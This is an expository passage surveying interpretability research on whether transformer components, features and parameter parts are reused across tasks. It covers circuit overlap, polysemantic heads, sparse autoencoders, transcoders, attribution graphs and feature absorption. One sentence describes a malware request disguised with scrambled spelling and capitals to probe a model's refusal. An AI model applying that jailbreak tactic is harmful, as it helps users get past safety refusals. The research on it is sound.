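*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) made the first strong case for a shared algorithm. It compared IOI with Colored Objects. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ends with a question about the pencil's colour. The wording has little in common with an IOI sentence, but both tasks require the model to choose one item from a list in the prompt and copy it.

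They traced both circuits in GPT-2 Medium with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to selected later ones. Of the 32 heads among the most important for either task, 25 were important for both, the 78% overlap mentioned earlier. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so random sets of the same sizes would share about two.

Most of the IOI steps recur in Colored Objects. Some heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. Between these steps, three "content gatherer" heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question concerns, whereas in IOI inhibition heads signal which name to avoid. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

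GPT-2 Medium is perfect at IOI but got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right. Its inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore imposed the IOI pattern by forcing the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

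The intervention required knowing which colours were wrong, so the result doesn't mean that the model could have solved the task by itself. Adjusting only the negative mover head raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that head directly lowers the scores of the wrong answers, which would help whatever algorithm the model used. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence of a shared algorithm because those heads work mainly through the mover heads. As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore works on colours as well as names, although the unmodified model doesn't use it well for colours.

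Two other tasks help distinguish the overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits from components that many tasks use. The circuit for comparing years has 18 components, of which three also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit for naming capitals has 16, of which four appear in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four are mover heads. Mover heads seem to serve many tasks, while the larger arrangement of components that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits share seems specific to tasks that involve choosing from a list.

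The overlap was weaker in larger models. In a preliminary check that didn't trace the full circuits, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task. The two tasks shared five of the ten in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the heads that mattered most for IOI in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, where they were less important. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks could share an algorithm without sharing many components.

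### Two ways of asking for a capital

A model should be most likely to reuse a computation when two prompts ask for the same thing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that state the task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They translated each head's output into the words it would make more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads, which they call lexical task heads, promoted words that describe the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms.

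Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues set a low bar for inclusion: a head needed only one matching word among its top ten, on at least 10% of prompts. Because they selected heads that produce words for the task, the heads' outputs are similar partly by construction.

Their patching experiment doesn't have this problem. They averaged the heads' outputs over one kind of prompt, either instructions or examples, and inserted the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't mention a task. Outputs from the two kinds of prompt improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though related tasks use some of the same heads. So the heads send much the same signal for both kinds of prompt and a different signal for a different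 task. The signal is only part of the mechanism, since it accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

One of these heads, head 25 in layer 16, produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's manufacturer. The head does the same thing in both tasks if we describe its role as indicating the kind of answer required, but not if we describe it as indicating cities. We need the narrower description to explain how the model finds capitals and the broader one to explain what the head does in general.

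Some individual neurons are also reused across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares arithmetic written as symbols, as code and as word problems. The most important neurons form a small core common to all three formats, while lower-ranked neurons are increasingly specific to one format. The measured overlap therefore depends on how many of the top-ranked neurons the researcher includes.

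The kinds of heads in a shared core can also help show whether tasks share an algorithm or only general machinery. In Makou and colleagues' copying circuits, previous-token heads were overrepresented among the recurring heads, and attention sinks, which contribute nothing to copying, were underrepresented. We would expect this pattern from a shared algorithm. By contrast, the core that Li and Subramani found in Llama includes an attention sink, which suggests general machinery.

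### A shared answer format

Two tasks may also share components only because their answers have the same form. Many test tasks have "yes" or "no", a letter, or a number as the answer. A model could process the questions differently but use the same heads to produce the answer.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) encountered this problem in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C, and measured how the balance between the letters changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They selected eight heads that drove this effect, then tested them on a task in ordinary English, where the model reads 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answers whether more of them support one state than the other.

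Its accuracy on this task was 77.2%. Ablating the eight heads lowered it by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the English task itself. The heads evidently matter to both tasks. They might weigh evidence in both, or they might only help turn a decision into "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

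A further test suggests that the form of the answer strongly affects which heads are selected. The test kept the letter strings the same but changed the two words the model had to choose between. Heads selected for the original pair ("various" and "successful") had an overlap of 0.61 with those selected for "yes" and "no", 0.39 for "A" and "B", and 0.24 for "cat" and "dog". Some of this difference is noise, because repeated searches on randomly ordered strings could overlap by as little as 0.56 even with the same words. But 0.24 is well below that, even though the prompts contained the same evidence.

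*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and how similar two sentences are in meaning. The circuits for both tasks include the same three late attention heads, which pass information to the position where the model gives its rating, whether the rating is a number or a category. These heads may only carry the model's judgment to that position, so the overlap doesn't show that the model judges grammar and meaning in the same way.

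One way to check for this is to vary the question and the answer format separately. If two tasks share heads only when their answers have the same format, those heads probably handle the answer format rather than the question. Hanna and colleagues found low overlap between tasks, and Li and Subramani found high overlap, but both used sets of tasks whose formats partly differ, so neither result establishes how much of the sharing comes from the answer format.

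### Heads with several jobs

The best evidence that unrelated functions sit in one component comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. Each feature is then a direction d that one can cut into pieces, one per head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is the length of its piece divided by the total length of all the pieces:

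h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i, j)‖

For each of the 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest shares and examined the text that activated them. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. They conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

They checked one of these, head 2 in layer 10, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" is followed later by "Image 5/8", and that it predicts the apparently random characters at the end of a web address. They built a dataset for each task and ablated the layer's heads one at a time. On both datasets, ablating head 2 increased the model's error more than ablating any other head in the layer. Circuits for the two tasks would therefore share this head, although the tasks have no obvious computation in common.

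The 90% figure is a rough estimate. Ten features are a small sample of what a head does, so some of the 14 heads may have other roles that didn't show up. Conversely, features that look unrelated may follow a common pattern that the researchers missed. The method also favours features that mostly belong to one head, so it provides little evidence about functions that several heads carry out together.

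Even heads with the same label can differ. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, which are heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what came next. Kissane and colleagues found that head 1 mostly does this when at least two tokens match, while head 5 does it after a single match. When they changed the text so that only one token matched, head 1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's stayed at 0.43. Describing both heads as general copying machinery would hide this difference.

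One head can also have opposite effects within a single task. In IOI, the heads that detect the repeated name also signal whether it originally came before or after "and", and an S-Inhibition Head passes this signal to a Name Mover Head. The signal directs the Name Mover's attention away from the name after "and" if that name is the repeated one, and towards it otherwise. Both effects favor the right name, but "inhibition" describes only the first. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that the two name orders produce different signals.

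### The same facts with a different question

An ideal test of whether a head's role depends on the task would keep the information in the prompt fixed and change only the question. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) does this with facts about three points, A, B and C. Each prompt states which of the links from A to B, B to C and A to C exist. One question is whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and another is whether the direct link from A to C exists.

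The study covered five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each, the researchers chose three attention heads and a later point in the residual stream, shifted each head's output slightly, and measured how much the later sites changed. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question while keeping the facts and the model's weights the same more than doubled the earliest head's influence on the latest one, but reduced its influence on the residual stream by about a fifth.

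A second experiment kept even the written question fixed. Mohapatra and Bassett gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts that numbered the facts and asked about one of them. They calculated the average difference in activations between prompts asking about Fact 1 and those asking about Fact 2. While the model processed the question, they added this difference at layer 12 if the question was about Fact 1 and subtracted it if the question was about Fact 2. On all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, both models switched to the answer for the other fact.

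The heads changed in the same way. Mohapatra and Bassett measured each head's response to each fact, meaning how much the head's output changed when the fact went from absent to present. For the last of the three heads in Gemma, when the written question was about Fact 1, the edit reduced the response to Fact 1 from 16.4 to 0.14 and increased the response to Fact 2 from 0.21 to 16.7. The corresponding head in Qwen changed almost as completely.

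This doesn't mean that these heads decide the answer. Restoring either of the two later heads to its original output, with the edit still in place, reversed less than 2% of the shift in the model's preference. Many other heads had switched to the new fact too.

### Predicting what one head does to another

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the connection between two heads changes. They shifted the earlier head's output in two directions, once without the edit and once with it, and recorded the changes in the later head. Each condition gave a map, a matrix that turns a change in the earlier head into a predicted change in the later one. If aₖ is the measured change in the earlier head for direction k, and bₖ is the resulting change in the later one, the map is

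M = ½ Σₖ bₖaₖᵀ / ‖aₖ‖²

They then replaced the earlier head's output with what it would be if one fact in the prompt were different, and used the maps to predict how the later head would respond. The average of the two maps is a description of the connection that does not depend on which fact the model is reading.

| Prediction | Mean squared error in Gemma | Mean squared error in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
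| The later head doesn't change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the map for the current condition instead of the average map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. Compared with predicting no change, the map for the current condition reduced the error by 82% in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. Because neither map predicts much in Qwen, one can't improve much on the other, so the difference between the models doesn't show that the connection is ten times more stable in Qwen. The maps cover only two directions and assume that the response is proportional to the change, and either limitation could explain why they work poorly in Qwen.

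So there is strong evidence in both models that the same heads respond to different facts, but only in Gemma is there strong evidence that the connection between them changes. Even in Gemma, the fixed description removes 60% of the error, so it is still useful despite losing a good deal of information.

The connection can also vary within one task. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned both models on questions about these links and asked whether two of them were both present. They made the same change to the earlier head when the second link was present, so the answer depended on the first, and when the second link was absent, so the answer was "no" regardless. The later head's response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the answer depended on the first link. In Gemma, the effect appeared for only one of the two links once they subtracted the effect of scrambled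 changes of the same size.

### Can a fixed subgraph describe a changing role?

A head's weights are fixed, so it applies the same function to every input. Its role varies between tasks because it receives different inputs and because later components process its output differently. A fixed subgraph can therefore contain the right components for both tasks, but it shows only which edges matter, not what they carry.

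For some heads, a broader description makes up for this. "Passes on the requested fact" covers the later heads in Gemma before and after the edit, and "indicates the kind of answer required" covers the head that produces both "cities" and "companies". These roles explain why the heads appear in several circuits. But the description is incomplete unless the circuit also includes whatever determines which fact the head passes on or which kind of answer it indicates. Circuit discovery can easily miss that part, because the part's output is usually much the same on the clean and corrupted prompts.

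No single broader description covers a head that copies digits and also completes web addresses. A circuit has to specify which of the head's functions a task uses, and a node that stands for the whole head can't do that. Splitting the circuit by task helps only if a component's function stays the same throughout the task. In IOI, the function changes with the order of the names, so one diagram for the whole task would have to combine two opposite signals in a single edge.

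## Are features better units than tasks?

Researchers can try to give each of a head's functions its own node by splitting the model's activations into features before choosing a task, then tracing which features affect which others. A task is then a set of inputs that uses some of the features, and two tasks overlap in the features they both use.

### Splitting activations into features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero:

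f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and the matrix W_enc and vector b_enc are learned. The decoder tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction vᵢ per feature, each scaled by how active that feature is:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

The last term, ε(x), is the error, meaning whatever the features fail to reproduce. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖ε(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

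so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping few features active. The researcher sets λ, which controls the trade-off, and the number of features, called the size of the dictionary. No task enters the training, only a large body of ordinary text.

### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2025) used these features as the nodes of a circuit. They attached autoencoders to the attention layers, MLP blocks and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and treated every feature and error term as part of the model's computation. They then looked for circuits that match a verb to its subject in the usual way. They compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", used gradients to score nodes and edges, and kept those whose scores passed a cut-off.

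In the feature circuits, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the models' performance. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because one error node can carry everything an autoencoder missed at that point in the model. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell sharply. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

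The small circuits are easy to follow. For sentence openings like "The girls that the teacher sees", some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the inserted clause ends, and the model uses them to bring the subject's number forward to that point. But the 86-node Pythia circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted this way had a faithfulness of only 0.21. They chose a small circuit to keep the labelling manageable.

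### Finding behaviours without naming them

The same method can work without a person choosing the task. Marks and colleagues used Michaud and colleagues' approach to cluster Pythia-70M's next-token predictions on a large collection of text, then built a feature circuit for each cluster, thousands in all. There were no corrupted prompts, so they estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the probability of the actual next token.

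One cluster contains sequences that count upwards, such as a list of instructions that has reached "Step 4". Another contains sentences where the next word is "to", as in "he would like Britain to". The circuits showed that both clusters combine distinct mechanisms, although each looks like a single behaviour. In the counting cluster, some features represent succession in general, including in letters and Roman numerals, while others detect that "3" followed "Step" earlier and retrieve the 3. In the "to" cluster, one feature responds to words that can take an infinitive and another to the objects of verbs and prepositions.

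So automatic discovery has the same problem that Rai and colleagues found with ordinary datasets, where one circuit can cover several mechanisms. Features at least make the mixture easier to see, because a person can read what each feature responds to. The clusters still depend on how one measures similarity between predictions, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating them as an open problem.

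### Replacing the MLP blocks

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes the input to an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output. It can therefore replace the block, and researchers can trace how earlier features produce later ones.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If aᵏ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ is

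ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} aᵏ

Replacing all the MLP blocks with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original half the time. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

Matching half the time isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add back the errors, and they hold fixed the original model's attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its activations. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, by construction. The adjustments also make the effect of one feature on another linear. If source s has activation aₛ and connects to feature t with weight w, the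 edge between them has strength

A(s → t) = aₛ w(s → t)

and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 0.6 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.2 from an error node. Its input is 2.0, of which a tenth is unexplained.

The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

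B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes" to make a diagram that a person can read.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the paths in it need to be tested on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin alongside a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. Suppressing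 the Texas features and activating the California features from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

### An addition feature outside arithmetic

The sum 36 + 59 best illustrates what features offer over tasks. Haiku's graph has one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. The second path includes a feature that responds when the model is adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

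Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that an arithmetic dataset would not include. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

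A feature that adds a 6 and a 9 would appear in both a circuit for arithmetic and a circuit for citations, because both tasks can require that addition. This overlap identifies a computation that the two circuits share and that we can describe, while an overlap in attention heads or MLP blocks often doesn't.

How the model uses the result still depends on the context. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but they also feed into the calculation of 27, and other features that respond to the longer expression favour the second use. A feature's description therefore stays the same across contexts, while the importance of its connections varies.

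Pruning can hide this kind of sharing. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the pruned graphs would therefore understate how many features the languages share.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the findings cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

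### What the features miss

The largest cross-layer transcoders had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. The error matters more on some prompts than on others. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

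They reply that error nodes at least show how much of a computation is missing, and that larger dictionaries reduce the error. But an error node counts as one unit however much of the computation it carries, so a poor dictionary could produce a circuit that looks small and faithful because its error nodes carry what the features miss.

A larger gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. For example, after a sentence about visiting "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". Much of the IOI circuit consists of heads that control where other heads attend, so this kind of graph would miss the part that Wang and colleagues' component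 circuit explains best.

### The list of features depends on the dictionary

If features are the model's real parts, different dictionaries should find roughly the same ones. But features tend to split in larger dictionaries. A small dictionary may have one feature for words that begin with L, while a larger one has separate features for "L" and "l". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) don't consider this a serious problem by itself, since both versions are easy to recognise and either may be more useful for a given purpose.

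Feature splitting becomes awkward when a researcher wants a general feature and can't find it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". The dictionary also had a feature for "short", whose direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Once they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

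This happens because the training objective penalizes feature activations. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. Representing the word with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them represents it just as accurately with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore lowers the penalty by switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. Their autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorbed one into another when the second appeared only alongside the first. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by others, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

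This affects circuits too. A circuit for naming first letters would use the general S feature for most words that start with S and a different one for "short", even if the model handles all of them the same way. Some of the variation that Li and Subramani found between feature circuits for single prompts may therefore come from the dictionary.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests whether a large enough sparse autoencoder would find one set of units suitable for every purpose. It compares autoencoders of different sizes and finds that some features in the larger ones resemble features in the smaller ones, while others are new. It also breaks features down into smaller interpretable parts. It concludes that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce such a set, and it recommends trying several sizes.

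Ameisen and colleagues deal with feature splitting by grouping similar features into supernodes, and suggest that hierarchical dictionaries may eventually do better. Grouping works well for a single diagram, but it takes judgment, and the right groups vary by prompt. Three features for the word "digital" belong together when the model is writing an acronym, because only the initial D matters, but their differences may matter in other prompts.

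### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine many graphs into a description of the whole model. One option is to read the connections between features from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. For features i and j, the connection Vᵢⱼ is the inner product of what i writes to the layers before j and what j reads. But because millions of features share one residual stream, every feature connects to every later one to some extent, and many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together.

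Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by weighting each connection by how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together:

V′ᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. A connection between features that never occur together becomes zero, and far more of the top connections make sense. However, the ranking then depends heavily on the text. The method also loses inhibition, since a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time.

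The clearest global picture came from keeping only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the connections between these features were interpretable. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both lead to a feature for saying a number that ends in 5. But choosing features by their activity on sums still means choosing a task, in this case addition.

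Another objection is that a transcoder learns to imitate the model's activations and could do so through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training text wouldn't guarantee the same mechanism. When a prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder attributes everything to Copenhagen features in the first layer. Its graph is simpler, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the model builds up the answer gradually.

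The researchers defend the graphs on the grounds that their predictions can be checked by intervening on the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. A disturbance had similar effects in the adjusted replacement and the original model one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. The case studies usually test whole groups of features, at whichever layers give the largest effect, so they support the broad outline of a graph more than its individual edges. Methods that decompose the original model's weights try to avoid relying on a replacement that imitates it.

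### Are neurons enough?

There would be less reason to use learned features if the model's own neurons worked just as well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons.

Those comparisons often used the entries of an MLP block's output instead of its neurons. An MLP block computes a long list of values, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes the results to produce its output. The neurons are the values just before the mixing. Because the function acts on each value separately, individual neurons are more likely than output entries to have distinct roles. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

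The scoring method accounted for the rest of the gap. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. With relevance patching (RelP), a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. This circuit is as sparse as those Arora and colleagues obtained from sparse autoencoders, and it requires no dictionary training and has no reconstruction error.

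They then repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among Haiku's features, and changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

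However, a small set of neurons can control a behaviour and still be hard to interpret, because each neuron may also do several other things. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they chose the 23 neurons by hand with the help of descriptions written by a language model. In Marks and colleagues' study, people rated learned features as much more interpretable than neurons, but the units counted as neurons included the kind of output entries that Arora and colleagues reject. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they had first switched off all weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that the more direct test, running the same tracing method on all the neurons, is missing.

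The sparsity result may not extend to every task either. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about ten times larger than their feature circuits, although they chose units by frequency of recurrence rather than by faithfulness. For now, learned features don't seem necessary for finding a small set of units that controls a simple behaviour. The argument for using them is that they are easier to understand individually, but because of absorption, even a feature with an obvious meaning can be misleading.

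### Where the choice of task returns

With features, one important step no longer depends on choosing a task. Researchers use the same dictionary for every prompt, so they can recognise the "6 + 9" feature in a citation without having thought of citations as a task. With per-task circuits, they would have had to collect citations and search for a new circuit, and they would probably have found an MLP block that also appears in every other circuit.

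Researchers still have to choose what to explain, because an attribution graph starts from a particular prompt and output and depends on both. Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas question because it seems to need two steps. Their graph for an addition problem omits many features that only indicate that the text involves numbers. They call these features "boring", although the model needs them. Mean ablation similarly leaves general-purpose components out of a circuit.

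Feature-level analysis can also depend on contrasting prompts. An attribution graph shows only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being suppressed. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which it suppresses when it recognises a name. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and they expect many future analyses to need such pairs. The choice of pair determines which suppressed features researchers find, much as the choice of corrupted prompt determines what an IOI circuit contains.

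## Can the weights be divided into mechanisms?

Features describe a model's activations, which are the results of its computations. The weights do the computing, so dividing them up might bring us closer to understanding how the model works. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of parameter components, so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. The researcher supplies a large body of ordinary text without naming a task. If the model needs the same component on many different inputs, that component is a candidate mechanism.

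### A network with known mechanisms

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested this idea on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One was a toy model of superposition, which has to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then restore them. Suppose it has five features and two dimensions. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W has two rows and five columns, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column i of W, the pair of numbers wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced, like the corners of a pentagon.

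When only feature 3 is present, the network needs column 3 to store it and to restore it. The other four columns multiply zeros on the way in. On the way out, they produce 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for the other two. If each constant is slightly below −0.31, ReLU turns all four into zero. Removing any amount of the other columns therefore wouldn't change the output.

To recover the mechanisms, a method must use only the trained weights and the data to find five parts, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the network by hidden unit would give only two parts, and nearly every feature would use both. Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method recovered the known mechanisms in this network and in all the other toy models they tried, including some with mechanisms that spread across layers.

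### Four demands

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a language model. To save memory, they start with pieces that may be smaller than whole mechanisms. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of subcomponents, each built from two vectors:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

A subcomponent's output is u(v · x), the vector u scaled by how strongly the input x points along v. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

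A second neural network then gives each subcomponent a causal importance, g, at every token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that one should be able to remove any amount of it without affecting the output. To enforce this, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always keeps its full strength. If g is 0, its strength is r.

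They train the subcomponents and the importance network together, using five losses to enforce four demands.

| Demand | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The parts sum to the model's weights | A penalty on the size of Δ |
| The model needs few parts on any input | A penalty on the causal importances |
| Any set that contains the needed parts gives the right output | Two penalties on changes in the output, one for random values of r and one for the most damaging values an optimiser can find |
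| Each part is simple | The restriction to one reading and one writing direction, and a penalty on parts that the model needs often |

Without the last requirement, the whole model could count as a single part that is necessary for every input. The restriction to two vectors isn't enough alone, because two unrelated computations can sometimes fit into one subcomponent. The frequency penalty is lower when they are separate. For a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 9,970 for one subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens, and totals about 8,970 for two subcomponents with an importance of 1 on 500 tokens each. The penalty on causal importance is the same in both cases.

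### Parts that cancel

The third demand is stricter than ordinary circuit faithfulness. Suppose subcomponent A adds 2 to the right answer's logit and subcomponent B subtracts 2. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, but ablating only one moves it by 2. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so a circuit without A and B would pass. The third demand also covers ablating only one of them, so both count as needed. Something similar could happen in IOI, where Name Mover Heads raise the right answer's logit and Negative Name Mover Heads lower it.

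This matters when researchers want to combine explanations. Suppose the parts in S₁ explain the model's output on prompt x₁, and those in S₂ explain its output on x₂. Under the third demand, the two sets together must still work for both prompts:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

Ordinary circuits have no such guarantee. If S₂ contains A but not B, adding S₂ to a circuit for x₁ that omits both A and B will change the circuit's answer on x₁.

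This requirement also rules out parts that only memorise. Suppose one step of a model passes on two numbers unchanged, and its inputs in the data point in only five evenly spaced directions. A separate part for each direction could produce the right output for that direction by itself, but with all five parts switched on, the output would be 2.5 times the correct size. Feature dictionaries can split a general computation into special cases like these, because they don't have to keep the output unchanged when inactive features are switched on.

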